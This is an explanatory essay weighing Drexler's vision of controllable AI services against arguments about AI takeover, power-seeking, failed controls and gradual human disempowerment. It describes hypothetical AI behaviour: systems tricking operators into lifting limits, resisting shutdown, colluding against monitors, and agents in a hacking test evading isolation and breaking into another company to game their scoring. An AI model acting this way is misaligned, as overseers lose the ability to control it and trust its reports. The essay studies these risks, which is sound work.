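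Drexler also hopes that countries will use their new capacity to build defences so strong that attacking becomes pointless. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a nuclear state with an effective missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so a rival might strike before the shield was finished. Drexler wants countries to deploy such defences together and let each other verify them. That might avoid the problem, but they would have to reach an agreement before the defences could protect them.

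Advanced AI might make some agreements much more binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated armies that cannot break a treaty, which would let countries bind themselves in a way they never could before. Each country would gain by giving up the option to break the treaty, much as Schelling's house buyer gains by giving up the option to pay more. But such a treaty might stay in force after both countries came to regret it.

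Drexler expects competition to push people into letting machines make fast decisions, such as those on a battlefield, but not strategic ones, because strategy depends more on quality than speed and leaders like to keep their authority. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have happened if the century after 1925 had run ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. If AI speeds up weapons and crises but not human thought, even strategic decisions will start to depend on speed, as battlefield ones do. Leaders would keep the formal right to make those decisions but have too little time to make them well.

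### What Drexler leaves out

Owen Cotton-Barratt warmly recommends Drexler in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* and thinks most people who dismiss Drexler have misread him. Cotton-Barratt also lists several important questions that Drexler says little about.

One open question is when people would want agents even if good services were available. A shop owner who falls ill may want an AI system to run her business for a month without asking her to approve every order. Drexler's model allows for agents with defined tasks, but "keep the shop going" is hard to define. If she gives the system a narrow task, it may let the business fail, and if she gives it a broad one, it will make many of the decisions that his model leaves to people.

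Economic concentration could also limit what people can do with AI. If only a few companies can afford the largest models, everyone else can direct AI only on those companies' terms. People might still have far more options than before, but the companies could raise the price or withdraw the service. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if human labour earns a much smaller share of income, most of the gains from growth will go to people who own capital and land, unless governments redistribute them.

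Cotton-Barratt also asks which changes will come first. Reliable inspection could prevent a war if it arrived two years before cheap drone swarms, but if it arrived two years after them, there might be no one left who wanted to sign an agreement. Finally, he asks how such a world could go badly wrong and what people could do now that would make a difference.

Drexler addresses some of these questions by assuming a good outcome and working backwards to find what it would require. He doesn't claim to predict what will happen. His account can show that a good outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Showing that it is possible is still useful, because people rarely work towards something they have never considered. An account that works backwards from success also tends to overlook the places where people could fail.

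### Obedient and dangerous

The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. Even a completely obedient superintelligence could do terrible harm if its owner wanted it to. He therefore thinks the amount of power a system confers matters more than whether a person or the system itself is in charge.

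He worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin," simple, cheap instructions that would let an individual or small group cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Suppose somebody finds one that a million people can follow, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that at least one of them will is about 63% a year. If ten million people can follow it, the chance is above 99.99%.

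Drexler's argument about shared gains works on parties who want resources and would hate to lose them, but not on people who want to end the world. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, looked for weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and nobody could have stopped it by offering it a larger share of the world's resources.

Nielsen thinks that somebody will probably discover recipes for ruin one day. He doesn't argue for this in detail, which he says would mean conveying a whole culture of expertise, but he draws partly on the history of physics. A few decades before 1945, hardly anyone suspected that bringing two lumps of metal together in the right way could destroy a city. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how probable it is. He also notes that the danger depends on what else people have. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm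 another that is already immune. Drexler's hope that AI will strengthen defences could therefore still be right, provided the defences arrive first, though the only defence against some recipes might be never discovering them.

Well-meaning people can also misjudge a powerful technology that they fully control. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but it reached 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

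One response is to let people use AI for good purposes and block the rest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, takes this approach. It says that never building such AI would be perfectly safe but would mean giving up higher living standards, deeper knowledge and easier innovation. Since many dangerous abilities are also useful, the paper tries to separate harmful requests from good ones. This could preserve most of what people gain, but it works only if the company can tell the difference and every other supplier of equally capable AI also blocks harmful requests, because a cult will use any supplier that doesn't.

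### Would a lesser machine do?

The philosophy paper *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* asks what people would gain from superintelligence that they could not get from less capable AI. It accepts that human-level AI would be valuable, since it could take over dangerous work and drudgery, but denies that the same reasoning justifies building superintelligence.

According to the paper, a machine with every possible mental ability at its highest level might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing that its answers would come too late. A more limited machine could answer in time but might lack an ability the problem requires. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees all get by with very different abilities, so there may be no single scale on which more intelligence is always more useful.

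Drexler has a good answer to this, which is that a collection of services doesn't need every ability at once because people can add a service when they need it. The paper's reasons for doubting current methods are also weaker than when it was published, given the mathematics scores that OpenAI claims. Some doubt remains because AI still does badly at some work that requires judgment.

One objection is that poverty and climate change persist partly because many people would have to act against their own short-term interests, a problem that a more intelligent machine can't solve by calculation alone. Suppose there are ten countries, and cutting emissions lowers a country's welfare by 4 points but raises the welfare of all ten, including its own, by 1 point each. A country that cuts alone loses 3 points, but if all ten cut, each gains 6. Even if every country knows this, none wants to go first.

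But technology can lower the cost of cutting emissions. If a cheaper source of energy brings that cost down to half a point, each country gains half a point by cutting alone, and they no longer need a treaty. Something like this has been happening with solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Drexler expects AI to do the same for many other problems, including by making it cheap to remove carbon from the air.

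The solar panels also support the paper's case, because engineers made them cheap without superintelligence. Superintelligence would add the solutions that ordinary research and lesser AI could not make cheap in time, and nobody knows how many of those there are. The paper is therefore right to reject some enthusiasts' proposal to let emissions rise now in the hope that a future AI will repair the climate. That would mean accepting a known harm in exchange for a benefit of unknown size and date.

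MacAskill and Moorhouse are far more confident that very capable AI is coming, but they also warn against leaving every problem to it. Some problems will arrive before it can help, and some solutions have to start while nobody yet knows who will hold power afterwards. For example, if two rivals each have an even chance of ending up with 900 or 100 units of a resource, and their utility is logarithmic, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a certain 300. Both therefore have a strong reason to agree on 500 each, but a rival that already knows it will get the 900 no longer has that reason.

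## Would people keep control of such systems?

Drexler assumes that people will keep control of AI systems, as do any two countries that agree to share the gains from AI. People can choose among the designs and treaties that AI makes possible only if AI systems keep doing what people direct them to do. Some of Drexler's critics instead expect an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems disempower people by seizing power.

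### Limits from outside, aims from within

The most direct reply to Drexler relies on the difference between *control* and *alignment*. Control here means giving a system a job so narrow that engineers can foresee nearly everything it might do, and limiting what it can see, spend and change. A system is aligned if people would be happy with its own aims even if nobody were holding it back. Control is enough for a program that sorts parcels, but a system that can run a company has so many ways to do its job that nobody could list the bad ones in advance, so its aims matter a lot.

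Drexler's plan depends on people using systems they can control to develop controls for stronger systems, and repeating this with each generation. If each step had a 95% chance of working, the chance that every control had held would be about 60% after ten steps and 21% after thirty. The odds would be better if each generation of AI made the next controls more reliable, as Drexler expects, but worse if the systems became harder to control faster than the controls improved, which is the concern raised in this reply. On this view, narrow systems can buy time and teach engineers a great deal, but at some point the systems' aims have to be right, perhaps on the first attempt.

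The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with enough to gain would look for a way around any outside limit, including by tricking a human operator into removing it. He expected outside limits on self-improvement to lead to "an arms race of measures and countermeasures." He also considered internal restraints, such as building a system to feel revulsion at a particular change to itself. This would prevent the change its builders had anticipated, but perhaps not others.

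### Drexler's answers

In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, Drexler argues that superintelligence "must be steerable, or nothing else matters." Planners should therefore assume that steering works and ask what else a good future would need.

Assuming that people will be able to steer superintelligence is a good way to plan how to prepare for it, but a poor way to decide whether to build it now. Suppose that building it now has a 50% chance of producing something people can steer, which would be worth 100. Waiting ten years raises the chance to 90% but lowers the value to 80, because many people will have died in the meantime. Failure is worth nothing. Someone who considers only the futures in which steering works will build now, since 100 is more than 80. Counting the failures reverses the decision, because waiting has an expected value of 72 and building now has an expected value of 50. Drexler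 does say that people must seek steerability as well as assume it, but they can't use his method to work out how much delay it is worth.

Drexler is more convincing when he argues that steering AI systems may not be so hard. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he compares AI developers to animal breeders, who selected dogs and cattle for usefulness and often made them worse at surviving in the wild. Intelligence therefore does not by itself bring a drive to survive. He admits that AI systems can still acquire one. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and to gain power, and may imitate them when the context calls for it. Training by trial and error and commercial pressure can also produce goal-seeking behaviour. But he thinks these dangers come from particular design choices, so people can avoid them by choosing differently.

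People may not want to keep control of such systems. The shop owner who falls ill would pay more for a system that doesn't keep asking her questions. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly argues that advanced AI need not consist of power-seeking agents, but that there may be pressures to build them. The danger from such agents may therefore be likely even if people could avoid it.

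Drexler's other answer is that people don't have to trust any single system. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes that some systems compete to suggest plans, others look for faults in those plans, and people choose among them. The systems might collude, but Drexler argues that collusion is fragile when it needs many participants, when they have different histories and objectives, when they can't communicate freely, and when a single defector can expose it.

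Suppose each of ten critics has a 30% chance of going along with a deceptive plan, and any one of them can expose it. If the critics decide independently, the chance that all ten go along with it is about one in 170,000. If they are ten copies of one model and always decide the same way, the chance is 30%.

A pessimist can answer that very intelligent systems might cooperate against people without exchanging messages, if each could work out what the others would do and all would gain from it. Drexler objects that this assumes every system is an entity with goals and that all of them will rebel. He is right that nobody has shown this, and his conditions should make collusion less likely. But developers have to create and maintain those conditions, and a company that runs thousands of copies of one model starts with critics that are very similar.

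### Why a machine might seek power

Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the main argument for expecting a takeover the Problem of Power-Seeking. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), the philosopher Adam Bales sets out a version that goes roughly like this:

1. AI will keep improving, perhaps faster and faster, because AI tools help researchers build better AI and profits pay for more research.
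2. AI systems may come to outperform people at many tasks, outnumber them, and hold important positions in armies and economies.
3. Some of these systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, because developers want them to or because training happens to make them that way.
4. Power helps with almost any goal, so many of these systems will seek it.
5. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that their goals include respect for people.
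6. So AI systems may gain a great deal of power and use it in harmful ways.

The fourth step, known as *instrumental convergence*, doesn't require the machine to be hostile or ambitious. A system that proves theorems and one that sells shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could do its job if somebody switched it off.

How much power a system would seek depends on the scope of its goal. Bales imagines one stock-trading system told to make as much money as it can, with no limit on when or how, and another told to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The first always has a use for more money, while the second has almost none and finishes in a minute. Drexler intends his bounded services to resemble the second. He accepts in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and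 protect itself.

Such systems might succeed in taking control partly because people would already have given them much of what they needed. For example, an AI that already ran a country's power stations wouldn't have to capture them. The systems would still have to coordinate, unless one was strong enough to act alone.

### Power to and power over

Even if AI systems gain enormous power, people need not lose any. Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the ability to do things, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. One person can gain power-to without taking it from anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can do more too. The takeover argument shows that AI systems would have reasons to seek power-to, but it doesn't follow from this alone that they will have power over people.

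To close the gap, Bales first separates three kinds of loss that people could suffer. *Domination* means that AI has illegitimate power over them, unlike a good basketball coach, who tells the players what to do with their consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build decent lives, for example because they lack food, shelter or friends. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. One loss can occur without the others, since a person might have a lovely house and plenty of friends in a world whose future she cannot affect.

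Bales then describes two ways that powerful AI could leave people worse off. In one, AI systems take control of people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This applies only to systems of middling ability, because a weak system couldn't control people and a very strong one might not need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this middle range the "Goldilocks zone," and he isn't sure that it exists.

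Force would also have to work better than trade. Suppose a system could get 60 units of resources by trading with people. Trying to seize everything would leave it with 90 units if it won and nothing if it lost. If it values every unit equally, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above two thirds. If it needs just 20 units for a limited goal, even a 99% chance of winning is worse than trading, which gives it all it needs without the risk. People could lower the system's chance of winning by fighting back with AI systems of their own.

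On the other route, AI systems take land, energy and materials for their own projects until people have too little left, without ever trying to control them. This route doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because it could happen even if people were useless and harmless to the systems. But it does require either systems with nearly insatiable goals or so many systems with modest goals that together they use up the world's resources.

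Bales doesn't consider either route well established. He lists ten claims that matter to the case, including that some systems will have very broad goals and that force will beat cooperation. If all ten were necessary and each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the case would have an 11% chance of holding. That figure is too low, since Bales says people could be radically disempowered even if some of the claims are false, and several of the claims are probably correlated. He calls the existing arguments for the claims speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk.

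### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what its aims are, so they may differ from anything the developers intended. People evolved a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. A superintelligence could end up with tastes just as far from its training, and satisfying them could leave no place for people.

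Drexler claims that AI needn't want anything, but they reply that solving long and difficult problems already involves something like wanting. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it responds to every threat to its king. A system that could build a new industry would have to be just as persistent in getting past thousands of unexpected obstacles, which might include people trying to stop it.

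Their case mostly follows Bales's second route, so his doubts about the Goldilocks zone and about force don't apply to it. Yudkowsky expressed the idea in a 2008 essay that Bales quotes: "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else."

The best part of the book is its argument about testing. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. Developers can test only systems that are too weak to take over or too restricted to try. They then have to hope that a stronger and freer system will behave the same way, though the tests give little evidence that it will.

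But an untested system could turn out well or badly, so this supports great caution, but not the certainty of the title. Extinction would be nearly certain only if almost every aim that training might produce were both insatiable and indifferent to people. Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but that nobody has yet shown that they do.

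### A small share of the universe

The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if development continues on its present path, AI systems will probably take control of nearly everything but let humanity survive, perhaps in great comfort. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would want nothing from people and so would have no reason to mistreat them. Looking after people would take almost none of its resources, and training on human writing might give it the slight concern needed to do so. The essay suggests that people would likewise save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out if they could do so easily and safely.

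A reader of the essay used an analogy of Yudkowsky's to object that a superintelligence might not be generous even if generosity took few of its resources. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth's light and lose less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A couple of dollars is a similar share of a billionaire's fortune, and most people who want that from a billionaire don't get it. The essay's defenders answered that people do spend money to save endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI civilisation's resources would be plenty.

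Another reader called the outcome fragile, because people would die out if the AI systems cared a little less, whereas the systems might share real power if they cared a little more. Timing is also a problem, because a young superintelligence might want the Earth's own materials for its first factories. The essay's author admitted in the discussion that a stingy superintelligence could let everybody die and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, which might preserve the species but wouldn't help anyone alive now.

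If people do survive but own only a sliver of the matter and energy within reach, they can never catch up with AI systems that own the rest. How much a mind can grow depends on how much matter and energy it has to think with, and the supply is limited. According to the essay, a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies.

Whether this leaves people with more options or fewer depends on what it is compared with. If humanity kept one galaxy out of the 4 billion, each person alive today could have more than ten stars. That would vastly increase what each of them could do compared with now, but it is almost nothing compared with what humanity might have had by developing AI more slowly and keeping control. The essay favours the second comparison and suggests that a wait of even 1,000 years would be acceptable.

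I suspect most people would mind losing the galaxies less than losing their say in what happens. In Bales's terms, they would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. He is unsure whether to call a similar case disempowerment, since people there could still run a flourishing society in their own territory. The answer should depend on how secure that territory is. If people could defend it, they would be like citizens of a small country beside a huge one. If they kept it only because the AI systems remained kind, they would be like the well-fed population whose ruler could take everything away. Their descendants would also inherit the arrangement and be unable to renegotiate it.

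### An ordinary technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that events will go anywhere near this far. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find faults and regulators time to respond.

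Narayanan and Kapoor also think that intelligence matters less than power, and that people can decide how much power to give AI systems. Companies can keep control with methods engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system only the access its job requires. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work. They agree with Drexler that people can mostly keep control, but for a different reason. Drexler expects superintelligent services that people can direct, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and ordinary institutions to keep people in charge.

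In late 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, published a joint statement with some of the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. Both sides agreed that a system able to match the best people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. Much of their dispute is therefore about how quickly this would happen.

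Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a reason to expect companies to adopt AI faster than they adopted computers. Computers spread slowly because companies needed technicians, security experts and special software, but a sufficiently capable AI could install itself and train the staff. The post considers regulation the best reason to expect a long delay, but notes that regulators have held up Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years and that some jobs need no government approval.

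Slow adoption in hospitals and banks would protect patients and depositors from untested systems. It would do much less to restrain the companies that make AI, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. If people lose control of a system, they may well lose it inside one of these companies, before any customer has adopted the system.

### When a test goes wrong

Suppose an AI company gives several hundred agents a hacking test and tries to keep them apart, but some find a way to exchange messages. Together they break into another company's computers to try to learn how their developer scores the test.

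Such a case would count against Drexler's claim, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that bounded tasks don't give a system reasons to seek power. A hacking test is a bounded task, yet it would have given these agents a reason to break into another company. Drexler does list "reward hacking," in which a system earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted, among the real risks that remain, but he thinks engineering and governance can deal with it. He could fairly add that the test was nothing like the arrangement he recommends, since the agents had similar roles and nobody had assigned half of them to check the other half. But he also relies on limits to communication, which the company in the example had tried to impose.

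It would also be a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because supervision would have failed at a company with every reason to get it right. A bank can survive a hundred unrelated mistakes a day if its staff catch most of them, but hundreds of agents acting together are harder to deal with, especially if the victim notices the attack before the supervisors know who is behind it.

Even so, this would not be a small takeover. The agents' goal of understanding a scoring system is narrow in Bales's sense and gives them little reason to go on acquiring power after the test ends. If the company can still stop the test and shut the agents down, people have lost control of an experiment but not of their future. A break-in during a hacking test would also be weak evidence of how often a system that schedules deliveries or reads scans would exceed its instructions. Agents that gave up points on their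 test to keep access to other companies' computers would be much better evidence that a takeover is possible.

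## Could people lose influence without any AI seizing power?

People could lose their influence even while every AI system does what its owner asks, if companies, governments and audiences stop needing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
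2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But much of the effect comes from the fact that nothing works without people's labour and thought.
3. AI could replace that labour and thought, which would weaken people's influence of both kinds.
4. Where companies or governments already gain by harming people, AI will help them do it more effectively.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it easier to lose it in the others.
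6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps for good. At worst they could not even feed themselves.

The argument is based mostly on how much societies depend on people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or an army run without them.

### A cup of coffee

Someone in a rich country can buy coffee almost anywhere, though the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it mostly don't know she exists. They supply it because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody pays her to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

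If AI does a worker's job more cheaply, she loses her wage and the small influence her spending had on what companies produce. She also can no longer go on strike, or hinder a harmful industry by refusing to work in it, since the industry can use AI instead.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies would replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result. A firm that checks every decision with a person may lose business to one that doesn't. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computers it runs on, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but have few such duties when they use AI. People also stop preparing for work they expect machines to take. A student who thinks AI will soon read scans won't spend ten years becoming a radiologist, so hospitals run short of radiologists and buy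 the AI sooner.

Earlier machines did narrow jobs and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. The argument assumes that AI will eventually do that part too, which it could not yet do reliably in 2026.

If it does, people might live well on investments or government payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In a harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If a data centre company will pay fifty times the rent a wheat farmer can pay for a field, the farmer can keep the field only if bread becomes far more expensive. Entertainment might then cost almost nothing while food and housing became unaffordable.

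### Ideas that outlive their followers

Some ideas, such as recipes and currencies, spread because they help people, and others spread because they exploit people's weaknesses. But even harmful ideas have always depended on living people to spread, so a sect that told its members to stop eating would soon die out. Kulveit and colleagues think this has limited how much damage an idea can do, and that AI could remove the limit. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading after it had ruined everyone who believed it.

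They give the small, early example of Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight and people did much of the spreading, but the character lasted partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

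*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that gives one of the fullest replies to the argument, points out that people would still be the audience, and if they have the money, they decide what sells. It adds that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are doing well. In the discussion under the essay, Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence political discussion among far richer Americans. The example shows that influence doesn't require wealth, but not that AI would create a culture nobody wants, because people run those accounts, and the essay predicts that people will also own the AI systems that produce culture.

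### Soldiers who can't refuse

A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, especially if their families are in it. A dictator also needs people to staff the secret police. AI could end this dependence on people by running the surveillance and eventually the weapons, and it might let a government stop protests before they start. Officials and judges also use their own judgment when they apply the law. If AI wrote and applied it instead, the law might become so complicated that citizens could not follow it without an AI of their own.

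Governments have also needed people's money. Those that relied on educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. A *rentier state* gets most of its money from a source other than its people, such as oil, so it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and needs much less from everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded mostly by taxes on AI companies to be in a similar position. Competition between countries would also push governments to rely less on people, since a government that kept people in charge of its defence might fall behind one that didn't.

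Norway is a counterexample, because it has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that income from AI would do the most damage where institutions are already weak. Norway's example is less reassuring about a government that could also do without human soldiers and officials, because Norway's government has always needed them.

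### A tax revolt, before and after

A simple example shows how much leverage people could lose through taxes alone. A country raises 100 units of tax a year. It can cover a shortfall of up to 15 units by borrowing and cutting less urgent spending, but a larger one would leave it unable to pay its police and army. At first, taxes on wages provide 80 of the 100 units. Later they provide 20, and AI companies pay the other 80. Every worker pays an equal share of the wage taxes, and the companies keep paying no matter what the workers do.

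| | Wages provide 80% of revenue | Wages provide 20% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost if half the workers withhold tax for a year | 40 | 10 |
| Share of workers who must withhold tax for a year to cause a shortfall of 15 | about 19% | 75% |
| Length of a general strike that causes the same shortfall | just over 2 months | 9 months |

Before the change, a revolt by fewer than one worker in five could force the government to negotiate. Afterwards, it would take three in four workers, and few strikers could live without wages for nine months. If wages provided less than 15% of revenue, even a revolt by every worker would fail.

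The table understates the change, because a general strike in the first case would also shut down companies and cut the taxes on their profits. Economic growth could make things worse. If total revenue rose to 1,000 while the essentials still cost 85, the 800 from AI companies would pay for them nine times over.

However, workers' leverage depends on more than the tax they pay. If the data centres still needed 500 technicians to keep them cool, those technicians could achieve more by striking than millions of other workers could.

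Workers who had lost this leverage would still have their votes. Pensioners pay little or no tax on wages, yet politicians in most democracies are wary of cutting pensions. One reader of Kulveit's later post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asked why modern economies support so many people who don't contribute to them. Another answered that the people who contribute care about those who can't. Workers also have a stake in pensions because most of them expect to grow old. AI systems wouldn't have these reasons to look after people unless somebody gave them similar ones.

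Laws can help too. A constitution can require elections, and a court can order a government to pay what it owes. These protections apply no matter who pays the taxes, but they work only if officials and police obey rulings that the government dislikes. A president who cancelled an election today would need thousands of people to go along with it. If AI did their jobs, he would need only the few people who give it orders, unless its developers had built it to refuse illegal ones.

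### How one loss leads to another

The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem but make citizens much more vulnerable politically, because they would depend on the government for their living just when it stopped depending on them for revenue.

The companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and the media, as tobacco companies did for decades. If they persuaded the public that limits on AI were old-fashioned, voters might elect a government that removed the limits, which would raise the companies' profits again.

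In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that people who study one part of society often expect another part to solve this problem. An economist might trust the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist trusts public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit calls this usual response a shell game because the solution is always assumed to be somewhere else. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the state and public opinion would also come to depend less on people.

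*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that these connections could work in people's favour instead. People start with money, votes and a culture that mostly suits them, and they could use each to protect the others. A loss in one area could die out or keep growing, depending on how strongly it affects the next. Nobody has measured this for whole societies, so an early loss might stay small.

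The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* account of AI risk also relies on harms that worsen each other, but it ends in collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kasirzadeh's main scenario, in which AI manipulates people, makes computer and biological attacks easier, spreads surveillance, erodes trust, destabilises the economy and infringes rights. A society might survive any one of these harms, but together they weaken its ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a cyberattack that closed the banks for a week might be only a nuisance if people believed the government's assurances, but it could start a panic if years of fake videos had left them believing nothing. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose their influence without any such shock, while living in great comfort.

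### Obedient to whom?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if AI did what its designers wanted, because each system could follow its instructions while the combined result was something nobody had asked for. A landlord might tell an AI to get the highest rent, a news site might tell one to keep its readers clicking, and a ministry might tell one to process housing appeals as cheaply as possible. All three could get what they wanted while a tenant can't afford her flat, never learns from the news why rents are rising, and has her appeal refused within seconds.

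*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that some people could lose influence, but not that everyone would. It argues that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen to them, and would have strong reasons to stop it. Kulveit replied that an institution's AI would serve the institution rather than whoever was nominally in charge. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, grew out of offices that collected money for medieval kings. It still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent.

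Another reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power without noticing. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, his son James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. The tax office therefore shows how a title can outlast the power that went with it, but not how people can lose power without noticing.

The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks people could lose their influence to AI that does what its developers want and settles conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. He agrees that this would not happen with AI that did what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. But nobody knows how to build such AI, and a company has more reason to pay for AI that serves the company.

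### Everyone, or everyone but the owners

The process could end either with everyone losing influence, including the people who own the AI, or with the owners and rulers gaining influence while most other people lose it.

The second outcome requires little more than current property law and a fall in the value of work. A simplified chart from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by Korinek and Suh's 2024 simulations, shows a scenario in which AI takes over all human tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task.

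An imaginary economy that makes only chairs shows how this could happen. Making a chair takes ten tasks, and each worker or machine can do one task a day. There are 100 workers and, until the last step of the example, 500 machines. Workers compete for jobs, owners compete to rent out their machines, and machines cost nothing to run.

| Tasks that machines can do | Machines | Chairs made a day | Each worker's daily wage, in chairs | Owners' total daily income, in chairs |
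|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 500 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 500 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 500 | 60 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 990 |

While machines can do no more than eight of the ten tasks, workers are scarce and some machines stand idle, so owners can charge almost nothing to rent them out. Once machines can do nine, only 60 workers are needed for the remaining task. The other 40 have to do work that a machine could do, so they can't ask for more than a machine costs to rent. They would replace any of the 60 who asked for more, so everyone's wage falls.

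After full automation, each worker can still buy as many chairs as at the start. But if one person owns all the machines, her income is 9,900 times as large as a worker's. She can outbid all the workers together for a house by the lake, a newspaper or a politician's attention, so the workers' options shrink wherever supply is limited. A ruler who commanded an automated army would have a similar advantage, because he would no longer have to share anything with soldiers to keep them loyal.

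*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts something like this unless AI is badly misaligned. People already own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition would probably force them to spend nearly all their income on the computers they run on, and governments could tax the rest. The essay estimates that all people losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess from rough notes, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Explaining how the owners would lose power too requires extra assumptions.

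People could lose influence if their assets grow more slowly than the economy. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 20%, after twenty years the family is 2.7 times as rich but has only 7% of its original share. An AI adviser could help the family choose better investments, but the family may not be able to buy the best ones. A commenter on the essay pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada at that time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. That restriction would hurt ordinary savers much more than people already inside those companies, so it is better evidence that influence would become concentrated than that everyone would lose it.

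Owners might also give their control away. An owner who approves every decision could fall behind one who lets AI run the business and decide how to reinvest the profits. Another commenter imagined people agreeing to let their AI take over after they had been rich and powerful for a hundred years. If enough of them did so, the others would have to follow or lose their position sooner. Concentration among a few owners would then be a step toward everyone losing influence.

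### Can ownership replace work?

If income from capital will matter most, one answer is to give everyone some capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a government could tax AI, hand out the money once, and require people to invest it and live on the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year.

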